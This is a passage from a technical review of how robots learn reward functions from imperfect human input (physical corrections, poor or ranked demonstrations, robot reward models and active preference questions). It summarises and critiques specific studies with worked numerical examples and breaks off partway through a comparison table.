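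| Push | Change in height | Change in distance | New weights, updating both | New weights, updating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down | −0.3 | 0 | (−0.3, 0.5) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Down and slightly towards the person | −0.3 | −0.2 | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Down and well towards the person | −0.3 | −0.4 | (−0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

If the robot updates both weights after the second push, it learns to lower the cup but also to give less weight to keeping its distance. Its next path may come too close, and the person then has to correct a change they didn't intend.

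As a remedy, Losey and colleagues propose updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. This assumes that people try to correct one thing with each push, though the next push can correct something else. Ideally, the robot would work out how the best path would change with each weight and pick the weight that best explains the push. That takes too long, so the robot assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The features also need comparable scales for the largest change to be meaningful.

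This works for the second push in the table but gives a worse result for the third, where the accidental change is larger than the intended one, so the robot learns only from the accidental change.

In a simulation, a scripted teacher tended to pull the robot's arm towards itself while lowering the cup. The teacher had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated all the features at once, and 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time.

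### Two studies with a real arm

For the first study with people, Losey and colleagues recruited ten members of the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The participants worked beside a JACO2, a seven-joint robot arm, as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed each person the desired path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little contact as possible.

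Learning from pushes reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the arm's movement, compared with impedance control (all p < 0.0001). People's average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10 out of 7. They did not find it more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode".

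This shows that a robot can learn something useful from real pushes within a single movement. It provides little evidence about awkward pushes, because each task had only one adjustable weight, so the robot could not learn about the wrong feature.

In the second study, with 12 people, the robot could adjust two weights, one for the cup's angle and one for its height. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other both were. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights much closer in direction to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the angle weight, which was already right, but left the learned path's height further from the target than updating everything did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues found this surprising. Pushes like the third one in the table could explain it,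 since the robot would ignore the drop in height whenever the cup tilted more than it fell.

In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer shifts in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things. But participants did not push for less time or with less force, and the arm's movements were no better overall. The researchers had also told participants how each version learned, which most people who push a robot would not know.

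### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

In both studies the robot had a feature for everything it needed to learn. Suppose instead that it has a feature for height but not for distance from people. If someone pushes the arm away from their body and it happens to drop a little, the robot will learn to carry the cup lower, even if it updates only one feature at a time.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, noticed that such a push is an odd way to lower a cup. A person who wanted that would have pushed down, with much less effort. The robot can therefore compare the actual push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, u*. It uses the difference to estimate β:

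β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the smallest sufficient push has a strength of 2, a push of strength 2.5 gives a β of about 1.6, while a sideways push of strength 10 that lowers the cup by the same amount gives about 0.04.

The robot then turns β into a probability that the push was about a feature it knows, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It shifts the weights in the usual direction, but the size of the shift depends on this probability, ranging from the full amount if the push was certainly about a known feature to zero if it certainly was not. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls this judgement situational confidence and extends it to demonstrations.

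To check the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a JACO arm as it carried a cup, with the robot's learning turned off. Each push was meant to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. The researchers then calculated β with some of these features hidden from the program, so the same push could count as relevant or irrelevant depending on whether the program knew the feature it was meant to change. Relevant pushes had a significantly higher β (p = 0.0017). Irrelevant pushes had a β close to zero, but they still changed the known features enough to mislead a robot that treated every push as relevant.

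Twelve people then took part in a live study with four tasks. The robot had the feature the person needed to correct in two of the tasks and lacked it in the other two. Bobu and colleagues measured how far the features of the arm's actual path were from those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot did significantly better than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no sign that caution made the robot do worse (p = 0.999). People also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot.

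They did not say that the cautious robot understood or completed the task better. This is unsurprising, because neither robot could learn what the person wanted when the feature was missing, and the cautious one only avoided learning something the person did not want.

### A clumsy person or a missing feature?

β can be low because the person wants something the robot has no feature for, or because they push badly when correcting something it does have a feature for. Relevant pushes in the recorded data had a wide range of β, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people made the correction. A bad enough push to correct the cup's height would look like a push about something else.

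Whether the person is clumsy or the robot lacks a feature hardly matters at the time of the push, because learning less is sensible in both cases, but it matters afterwards. A clumsy person's pushes are weak evidence, and a robot that discounts every one of them may never learn. If a feature is missing, more pushes will not help until the robot gains that feature.

Several pushes together might show whether a person is correcting for a missing feature or slipping at random, since pushes about a missing feature keep going in the same direction and random slips don't. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that robots lose important information when they treat each correction as an independent event. But a habit such as pulling the arm towards one's body also produces pushes in the same direction, so it could be mistaken for a missing feature.

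The efficiency test can also fail to detect a missing feature. If the arm blocks someone's view of a screen, they may push the arm straight down. This is an efficient way to lower the cup, so β is high and the robot confidently learns to prefer low paths, an error nobody will notice until the screen moves.

### Training the learning rule on mistakes

Discounting bad pushes wastes whatever information they contain. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, tried to make the robot draw the right lesson from them. They began by asking when an update brings the weights closer to the truth. If e is the gap between the true weights and the current ones, and s is the step the robot takes, the gap shrinks when

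‖s‖² < 2 e · s

The step must point roughly towards the true weights and must not overshoot them too far. Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that satisfy this condition a basin of attraction. Their method enlarges the basin by adding a correction to the ordinary update. A neural network produces the correction, which can never be larger than the ordinary update.

The network trains entirely on scripted teachers. The designer describes which preferences are likely, for instance that people either want the cup kept away from a laptop or don't care. The program picks a preference, computes the ideal push, adds random error, and adjusts the network so that as many updates as possible satisfy the condition. After training, a vague push tends to move the weights towards one of the likely preferences.

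In tests with 250 simulated drivers and 100 simulated arm teachers, this method beat both one-feature-at-a-time learning and the method of Bobu and colleagues when the teachers behaved as they had in training. When the teachers had preferences the designer hadn't expected, it did no better than the other two. It also lost its advantage with very erratic drivers, though not with erratic arm teachers.

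Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to push a Franka arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher of water. With the new method, people spent less time correcting the robot and regret was lower (both p < 0.05). With the two older methods, some people gave up after a few corrections, and others kept correcting the robot for a long time with little improvement.

The comparison gave the new method an advantage the older methods lacked, because its assumed preferences included the right answers to two of the three tasks. They did not include the right answer to the third, but the significance tests pooled all three tasks, so they don't show whether the method helped on the third.

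### Adding words to the push

The person in the worked example could have cleared up the confusion by saying "lower". Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined speech with physical corrections. A language model first picks out the features the person is talking about. A second call to the model suggests how much each weight should change, μᵢ, and how confident it is. For each feature i, the robot then applies the update

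wᵢ(new) = wᵢ + [σᵢ² / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)] ΔΦᵢ + [1 / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)] μᵢ

ΔΦᵢ is the change the push made to the feature. σᵢ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λᵢ is large when the person did not mention the feature.

Suppose Λᵢ is 1 for a feature the person mentioned. If the words are clear and σᵢ² is 0.1, the robot multiplies the suggested change by 0.91 and the push by 0.09. If the words are vague and σᵢ² is 10, these two numbers swap. For an unmentioned feature with Λᵢ at 100 and σᵢ² at 10, the robot multiplies the push by only 0.01 and the suggested change by even less. A person who says "lower" while pulling the cup towards themselves would therefore leave the weight on distance almost unchanged.

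With scripted teachers in a driving simulator, combining corrections with language greatly reduced the error in the learned weights. On a road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for corrections alone. A version that left the correction out of the update did about as well as the full method in some simulations, but its language model still received a description of how the correction had changed the features. The scripted phrases also closely matched the robot's features.

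In a pilot study with real people, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and both versions with language beat corrections alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and speech to teach a simulated car. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any single feature. The full method now had a lower error than corrections alone (p = 0.040) and the version that relied on language (p = 0.015). People ranked it above both, but did not find it significantly easier to use.

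One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the words kept the car from learning the wrong behaviour. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model inferred the meaning from the scene. These are anecdotes, and Abi Nader and colleagues have not yet measured how well the method handles contradictions.

Recording and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car would travel 60 to 120 metres before it learned from the remark. The method also relies on a fixed list of features, so if the person mentions something not on the list, the robot has no weight to change.

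### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot may have the right feature and still learn nothing about it, because the person was attending to other things. *Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with this problem in demonstrations, where the person guides the arm through the whole task. It gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(ξ)), summing over every feature i

If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations fit every value of wᵢ equally well. The person may have no preference about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

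The robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then asks for extra demonstrations of such a feature, and when learning from them, it assigns a high β to that feature and a low β to the others. In simulations with scripted demonstrators, the robot learned the reward faster this way than by asking about features at random.

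Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm. In one condition the robot asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed what it had learned, and in the third it named the neglected feature. The learned reward improved only in the third condition, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, and got slightly worse in the other two.

Most of this small gain came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations from the third condition also made the reward worse, and when the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation did change what people attended to, which justified relying on the new demonstrations for that one feature. People who only watched the robot's behaviour often misjudged which feature it had neglected.

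The explanation didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. The researchers also chose the feature it named, so it was always the right one. The study therefore tested how people respond to a correct question, and only the simulations tested whether the robot could find that question.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

None of these methods gives the robot a new feature. In an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person teaches a missing feature by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each of these paths.

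When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from anything next to the laptop, so the robot can't tell which object prompted the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) has the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the objects that moved can explain the correction.

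In their test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. With traces made by moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the whole area around both objects. When the traces were made by moving the laptop instead, a model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the true one. Two other models, which had to infer these relative positions, learned to avoid too wide an area.

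Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so the human teachers knew exactly what the program needed. They plan to study how users choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. So far the method learns only the feature, and the robot still needs another way to learn how much a detour around the laptop is worth.

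## Learning from poor demonstrations on physical robots

People correct a robot's mistakes when they push it, but they can make mistakes of their own when they demonstrate a task. A robot that only matches the feature totals of their demonstrations will do no better than they did. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) that if the reward is linear and several people give the same number of demonstrations, such a robot's reward will exactly equal the average of theirs.

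To outperform its teachers, a robot needs information beyond their demonstrations. A person could rank the demonstrations, or the program could make worse versions of them and learn from the difference. The program could also compare teachers of unequal skill, or account for controls that keep a skilled teacher from performing well.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Suppose a player guides a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes, which return the ball at 3, 4 and 5 metres per second. Ordinary IRL searches for a reward under which all three strokes are nearly optimal, so the result tends to favour a speed of about 4 metres per second. If the player also ranks the fastest stroke as the best and the slowest as the worst, a more natural explanation is that faster is better. A robot optimising that reward will return the ball at 8 metres per second if it can.

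Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built T-REX on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX uses a neural network to give each state a reward and adds up these rewards over each trajectory. It uses the comparison formula to adjust the network until higher-ranked trajectories get higher totals, which rules out the trivial answer of zero reward everywhere. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

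Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore takes a random segment from each of two demonstrations and labels the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. This produces thousands of labeled pairs, though some labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. In tests with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments.

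The resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration, both with simulated robots and in Atari games. They also performed well when the ranking contained many errors. But the demonstrations for the simulated robots came from a program early in its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true reward.

T-REX assumes that whatever made the best demonstration better than the worst will keep improving performance beyond the best. If all three strokes in the example were too slow to send the ball off the table, the ranking contains no evidence that a stroke can be too fast. The learned reward may then keep rising with speed, leading the robot to hit the ball past the table. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues added a standard penalty for joint effort, which discourages violent movements but would not keep a ball on a table. The network may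 also learn to reward a coincidence, such as the player holding the arm higher in the better strokes.

### Spoiling the demonstrations

Ranking takes people's time, and they may get it wrong. Three of the four T-REX researchers proposed a way to do without it in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator's behaviour and then mixes in random actions:

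π_η(a | s) = ηU(a) + (1 − η)π_BC(a | s)

Here π_BC is the cloned policy, U picks every action with equal probability, and the noise level η is the probability that an action comes from U instead of π_BC. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, then learns a reward from this ranking as T-REX does.

The method assumes that noise always makes behaviour worse. This is plausible for a roughly competent demonstrator, but a cloned policy that gets stuck against an obstacle may do better with some random movement.

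Consistent mistakes cause a more serious problem. If a player always swings late, the clone swings late too. D-REX ranks the clone's least noisy trajectories highest, and these reproduce the late swing most faithfully, so the learned reward will tend to favour swinging late. A person who ranked the original strokes might at least have preferred the less late ones.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and hold the total rewards of the first and last fixed at r₁ and r₃. The middle total that best fits the ranking is then

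r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2

whatever the noise levels were. A trajectory with 1% noise would get the same reward as one with 50%, provided the other two had 0% and 100%. In practice the network has less freedom than this, because it must give a state the same reward in every trajectory where it appears. But the ranking loss does contain nothing that would tell the network how much damage each level of noise did.

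### Fitting a curve of performance against noise

To find out how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. In each, performance followed an S-shaped curve:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

The four constants, which set the height, steepness and position of the curve, differed between tasks. On average, the curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under the assumption the paper attributes to D-REX.

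Their own method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward:

1. It runs an existing form of IRL on the poor demonstrations, which gives a rough reward and a policy.
2. It adds different amounts of noise to the policy and scores the results with the rough reward.
3. It fits the S-shaped curve to these scores, which smooths out some of the rough reward's errors.
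4. It trains a new reward so that the total for each noisy trajectory matches the curve at that noise level.

A policy trained on the new reward may then outperform the demonstrator. The rough reward is unreliable in situations the policy never encounters, so Chen and colleagues also added noise during the first step to cover more of them.

The table compares the two methods on three simulated robots. It shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards, averaged over five runs, and performance as a multiple of the demonstrations' average.

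| Simulated robot | Correlation, D-REX | Correlation, SSRR | Performance, D-REX | Performance, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.941 | 1.49 | 2.63 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.940 | 1.39 | 2.92 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.970 | 1.89 | 3.41 |

The performance figures overstate how well both methods would do with a human teacher, because Chen and colleagues trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which nobody would know in that case. The curve was also not enough by itself. On Ant, without the extra noise in the first step, SSRR's correlation was only 0.615, about the same as D-REX's.

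SSRR assumes that the S-shaped curve also holds for a policy learned from poor demonstrations, although the researchers established it with good ones. It also needs the rough reward to rank worse behaviour lower. That reward comes from a method that treats the demonstrations as good, so if the player always swings late, the reward will probably favour late swings. Smoothing the scores does not correct this error.

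### A table-tennis stroke

Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a real Sawyer robot arm with seven joints. A machine fed it table-tennis balls at a fixed speed and angle, and two cameras tracked them. The researchers guided the arm by hand through five deliberately poor topspin strokes. The balls barely cleared the net, travelled slowly and had little spin.

The researchers degraded the strokes by adding smooth random bumps to each joint's speed, because completely random speeds would have been unsuitable for a real arm. They used nine levels of noise, and the strokes clearly got worse from the lowest to the highest.

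The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also report 40% more topspin, which they judged by how sharply the ball dropped. The ball's measured downward acceleration rose by 14%, but gravity causes part of that acceleration, so the spin may have risen by more. The robot's strokes succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy learned with the ordinary IRL method that SSRR starts from.

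The improvement in speed and spin was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the comparison used ten successful strokes by the trained robot and excluded its failures. The result shows that the robot could hit the ball better than its teachers had demonstrated, but not that it always did.

### Cutting tissue with a surgical tool

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) applied T-REX to a task in which a robot cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. An upper piece of tissue was attached to a lower one at a single point. The robot had to find this point from the shape the upper piece took when pulled back, then move the tool there and cut.

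A program, not a surgeon, generated the demonstrations in a simulator. At each step it moved the tool either to an attachment point or to a random place, which produced wandering trajectories. These were then ranked by a formula that gave more reward the closer the tool came to an attachment point. The learning program received the ranking but not the formula. It also received the tool's position and images from a simulated depth camera, which another neural network had compressed.

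The resulting policy succeeded in about 80% of simulated attempts, compared with almost 90% for a policy trained on the formula itself. It clearly beat behaviour cloning, even when the cloned demonstrations were perfect. For this task, 815 comparisons, which a few people could provide, were enough to reach 80%. A simpler task with two spheres needed 6,525.

Karimi and colleagues then transferred the reward and policy to a real KUKA arm and tested them on beef muscle. The policy proposed 200 paths, and the robot followed the one with the highest learned reward. The learned reward only guided the tool to the attachment point. Once the tool had stopped there, a pre-programmed side-to-side movement made the cut.

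The robot succeeded in five of seven trials and stopped just short of the attachment point in the other two. The camera images in those two trials differed from the simulated ones, and the network that compressed the images reproduced them badly. These failures came from the move to real tissue, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works with poor demonstrations.

### Poor on purpose and poor by accident

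The table-tennis teachers held back, and the surgical demonstrator was a program that often moved at random, so neither robot learned from someone who was trying to do the task well and failing. Such demonstrations are useful for a first test because the researchers know what better performance looks like and can check whether the robot achieves it. But these demonstrations are easier to learn from than many natural mistakes.

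A deliberately weak topspin stroke is still a topspin stroke, only slower, and a skilled player has weakened it in the same respects that the researchers later measured. Random wandering has no consistent direction, so a ranking can easily separate it from progress towards the goal. But real teachers often make the same mistake every time, such as steering late or pulling a cup towards themselves while lowering it. D-REX and SSRR are particularly vulnerable to such habits because they learn what is good from the teacher's behaviour.

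T-REX might work better, since people can often recognise a good stroke without being able to play one. Karimi and colleagues cite evidence that untrained people can judge surgical skill accurately from recordings. This ability would help if some demonstrations contained less of the mistake than others. Karimi and colleagues leave it to future work to study how well non-experts rank demonstrations and how much their errors affect the reward.

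### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people give demonstrations, a program can try to work out who is good and learn more from them. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) learns a policy together with each person's level of expertise, which can vary from state to state, so someone might be good at motorway driving and bad at parking. But it treats poor behaviour only as noise around good behaviour, and it does not learn a reward function.

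Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea to IRL. In their model, demonstrator i acts on slightly wrong reward weights, w + εᵢ, and does so with a personal rationality coefficient βᵢ:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a))

Qᵢ is the value of an action under person i's wrong weights. The program estimates the shared weights w, which represent the true reward, along with each person's εᵢ and βᵢ. People with a higher βᵢ have more influence on the estimate of w. εᵢ captures a person's consistent bias, so the model can represent systematic errors as well as random ones.

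However, many ways of dividing a person's weights between w and εᵢ fit the data equally well. Suppose three drivers behave as though their weights on speed were 1, 2 and 6. The program could set w to 3 and the errors to −2, −1 and 3, or set w to 0 and the errors to 1, 2 and 6. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large errors. With a squared penalty, the shared weight with the lowest total penalty is the average, 3, which is correct only if the drivers' errors cancel out.

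In the grid-world test, the errors cancelled out on average because the researchers drew them at random from a distribution centred on zero. The method improved performance by about 30% over standard IRL. Demonstrators' real errors may all be biased in the same direction. If everyone flies a lunar lander as though gravity were weaker than it is, their shared mistake will distort the learned reward weights, w.

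The only human data came from skilled players of two Atari games, Space Invaders and Qbert. The researchers combined these recordings with games played by a trained program:

| Training data | Score in Space Invaders | Score in Qbert |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 768 | 8,049 |
| People only | 123 | 1,087 |
| Both | 910 | 9,336 |

On the combined data, the new method scored 17% higher than an IRL method that ignored differences in skill, and 41% higher than the 2022 method. All three methods did badly with the human data alone because the recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and timing from the games used in the test, not because the people played badly. The experiment therefore shows that the new method can use a mismatched source, but gives little evidence that it can estimate human skill. The grid world was the only setting in which Beliaev and Pedarsani checked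 whether the method recovered the right reward.

Newer work has not yet filled this gap. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions. If one driver acts well 80% of the time and another 20%, an action that belongs only to good driving will appear four times as often in the first driver's data. The program learns to guess which driver produced each action, and uses these guesses to estimate how likely the action is to be good. It cannot tell from the data which behaviour is good, so a person has to label at least one example.

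In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training only on the good part of the data, even when every demonstrator acted well just 5% to 15% of the time. Real drivers are unlikely to share the same bad behaviour, though. A sensible manoeuvre that only the weaker driver uses would look like a mistake. The program also rewards a policy during training using its estimate of the probability that an action belongs to the good behaviour, but this doesn't measure how much anyone values the result.

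### When the controls are the problem

Limited controls can make a good teacher give a poor demonstration. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider a person who moves a robot arm with a controller that works on one axis at a time. This person knows exactly what each button does but cannot move the arm diagonally, so they move it across, then forward, then down.

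A robot that copies these actions will move in the same slow steps. Li and colleagues instead learn how close each state is to the goal. A state that comes k steps before the end of a demonstration gets a proximity of δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. The robot's reward for each move is the increase in proximity, whichever action produced it.

An earlier method of this type pushed the proximity of states outside the demonstrations towards zero, so the robot lost reward as soon as it left the demonstrated path, even to take a shortcut. Li and colleagues instead use the robot's own attempts to fill in proximity values for these states. The program estimates each state's proximity several times with random parts of its network switched off, and accepts the estimates as reliable if they agree about as closely as they do for demonstrated states. When the robot travels between two states with reliable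 estimates, the program gives the steps in between evenly spaced proximity values.

For example, suppose δ is 0.95 and the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal, then rejoins it four steps later at a point 8 steps from the goal.

| Steps since leaving the path | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated steps to the goal | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Proximity | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

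Each step of the shortcut now earns a reward. The rewards add up to the same total on the longer route, but the robot discounts later rewards, so the shortcut scores higher. Early in training, the program ignores most of the filled-in values because its estimates are still unreliable. When Li and colleagues removed this precaution in one simulated task, the robot failed to learn.

In a grid world, a demonstrator who could not move diagonally needed 32 moves to reach the goal. The learner could move diagonally and averaged 25.2 moves, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods that Li and colleagues tried beat the demonstrator.

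For the test on a real arm, people used a game controller to give 550 demonstrations in a simulator. The task was to grasp a cube in one of three positions and lift it slightly. Li and colleagues trained policies in the simulator and moved them to a WidowX arm. The robot finished in 12 seconds with the new method and 100 seconds with behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, but by these times it is about eight times faster.

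These poor demonstrations arose more naturally than those in the other robot tests covered here, because the controller really did restrict people. But behaviour cloning is easy to beat on speed, since it also copies the pace of the button presses. T-REX might have been a fairer comparison, because it also learns from states alone and could have ranked the demonstrations by duration. Li and colleagues compared their method with SSRR but not with T-REX.

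The method also assumes that the person cares only about reaching the goal. If someone steers a cup of coffee around a laptop, the program may reward a shortcut over the laptop because it reaches the same goal sooner. Nothing in the demonstration shows whether the person chose the detour or the controls forced it.

### Reward models for many tasks

All these methods learn a separate reward for each task. Since about 2025, researchers have also been training general-purpose reward models, which take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and score how well the robot is doing. These models learn what counts as success at a task rather than what a particular teacher wants. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 such methods by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), the large datasets collected from human-operated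 robots consist mostly of successes, so they contain few examples that show the boundary between acceptable behaviour and failure.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, argue that reward models need to be trained on failed attempts too, because a robot that is still learning makes many mistakes and the reward model has to score them. The usual progress labels are hard to extend to failed attempts. In a successful demonstration, the label can simply rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, but in a failed one, progress may rise and fall several times. It is much easier to judge that a success was better than a failure.

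Robometer learns from both progress labels and comparisons. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The comparisons need no human judges because the program creates them by pairing successes with failures, pairing videos of different tasks, and playing parts of successful videos backwards to imitate lost progress.

To measure what each part contributed, the researchers trained three versions and tested them on videos from new scenes. Both scores in the table run from −1 to 1.

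| Training | Do scores rise during successful videos? | Do scores rank failed, partial and successful attempts correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The score on successful videos hardly changed, so a test on those alone would have missed the benefit. Adding the failures also added data, which may explain part of the last improvement. Many of these failures came from robots running trained policies, so the results are stronger evidence for including failed behaviour than for including people's clumsy but successful demonstrations.

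A label that rises steadily with time counts mistakes in a clumsy demonstration as progress. If an operator drops a cup, picks it up and finishes the task, the label still rises during the drop. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models and similar systems, and found that the best ones could rank whole attempts well enough to select good data. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task.

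*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) may offer an alternative to training on robot failures. It uses a general vision-language model with no extra robot training. The model first describes the video without being given the instruction, because including the instruction tends to bias the description towards success. It then scores the description against an explicit account of what success looks like. With GPT-6 Astra, this method beat Robometer on the same set of new scenes. In the same paper, cloning a mixture of good and poor demonstrations made a real robot worse, but using the model's scores to favour the better parts made it more successful and faster.

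## Learning from comparisons and ratings given by real people

People often find it easier to compare two trajectories than to demonstrate one, but each comparison gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The robot must therefore either choose its questions well or ask many of them.

### Choosing what to ask

In active preference learning, the robot starts with a belief, which gives a probability to every possible set of reward weights. It then repeats three steps:

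1. It searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should teach it the most.
2. It shows the pair to the person, who picks one.
3. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the two drives.

One way to choose the pair, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If the robot expects one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the question scores

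1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score is the share of the robot's belief that the answer should eliminate on average, before the robot rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It is highest, at 0.5, when both answers seem equally likely.

### One demonstration and fifteen questions

Comparisons are slow to find the right region of possible rewards but good at the fine detail, and demonstrations are the reverse. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore combined them in a system called DemPref. It first turns the person's demonstrations into a starting belief:

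b(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · Φ_D), for weights w of length at most 1

Φ_D is the sum of the feature totals of all the demonstrations, and β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The formula leaves out the usual sum over all possible trajectories, so if every route to a target passes close to a block, the robot will infer that the person likes being close to the block, even though they had no alternative. A small β_D limits this error, because later answers can then easily outweigh the demonstration.

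In simulations, the program learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. With a simulated Fetch arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations in that task. They also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question, so that at least one option was always reasonable. This helped most when the demonstration was poor.

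Fifteen participants trained a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person used two systems. With ordinary IRL, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated teacher. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and ran it on the real arm with the objects rearranged.

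People thought the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use that system again (both p = 0.02). Many had struggled with the keyboard controls. The IRL robot often didn't move toward the target, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. This hadn't mattered in the training layout, but in one of the test layouts the block was closer to the arm, so approaching the target lost more reward than it gained.

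People did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so people waited about 11 minutes in total for 15 questions.

In the study, replacing four demonstrations with 15 comparisons helped. No condition used comparisons alone, so only the simulations provide evidence that the first demonstration helps.

### Questions that are too close to call

One participant also found the questions hard to understand. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) trace such problems to volume removal. Suppose a car knows only that its passenger wants to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The question that splits this range in half is whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, and no passenger could tell. They also prove that showing the same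 trajectory twice always earns the highest possible score for volume removal, although the answer teaches the robot nothing.

They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when two answers are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one the robot cannot predict but the person can answer easily.

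The table applies both scores to the earlier example, with β = 1. The driver is equally likely to be hurried, with weights of (3, 1) on speed and distance, or cautious, with weights of (1, 3).

| Pair of drives | Chance a hurried driver picks the slower one | Chance a cautious driver picks the slower one | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
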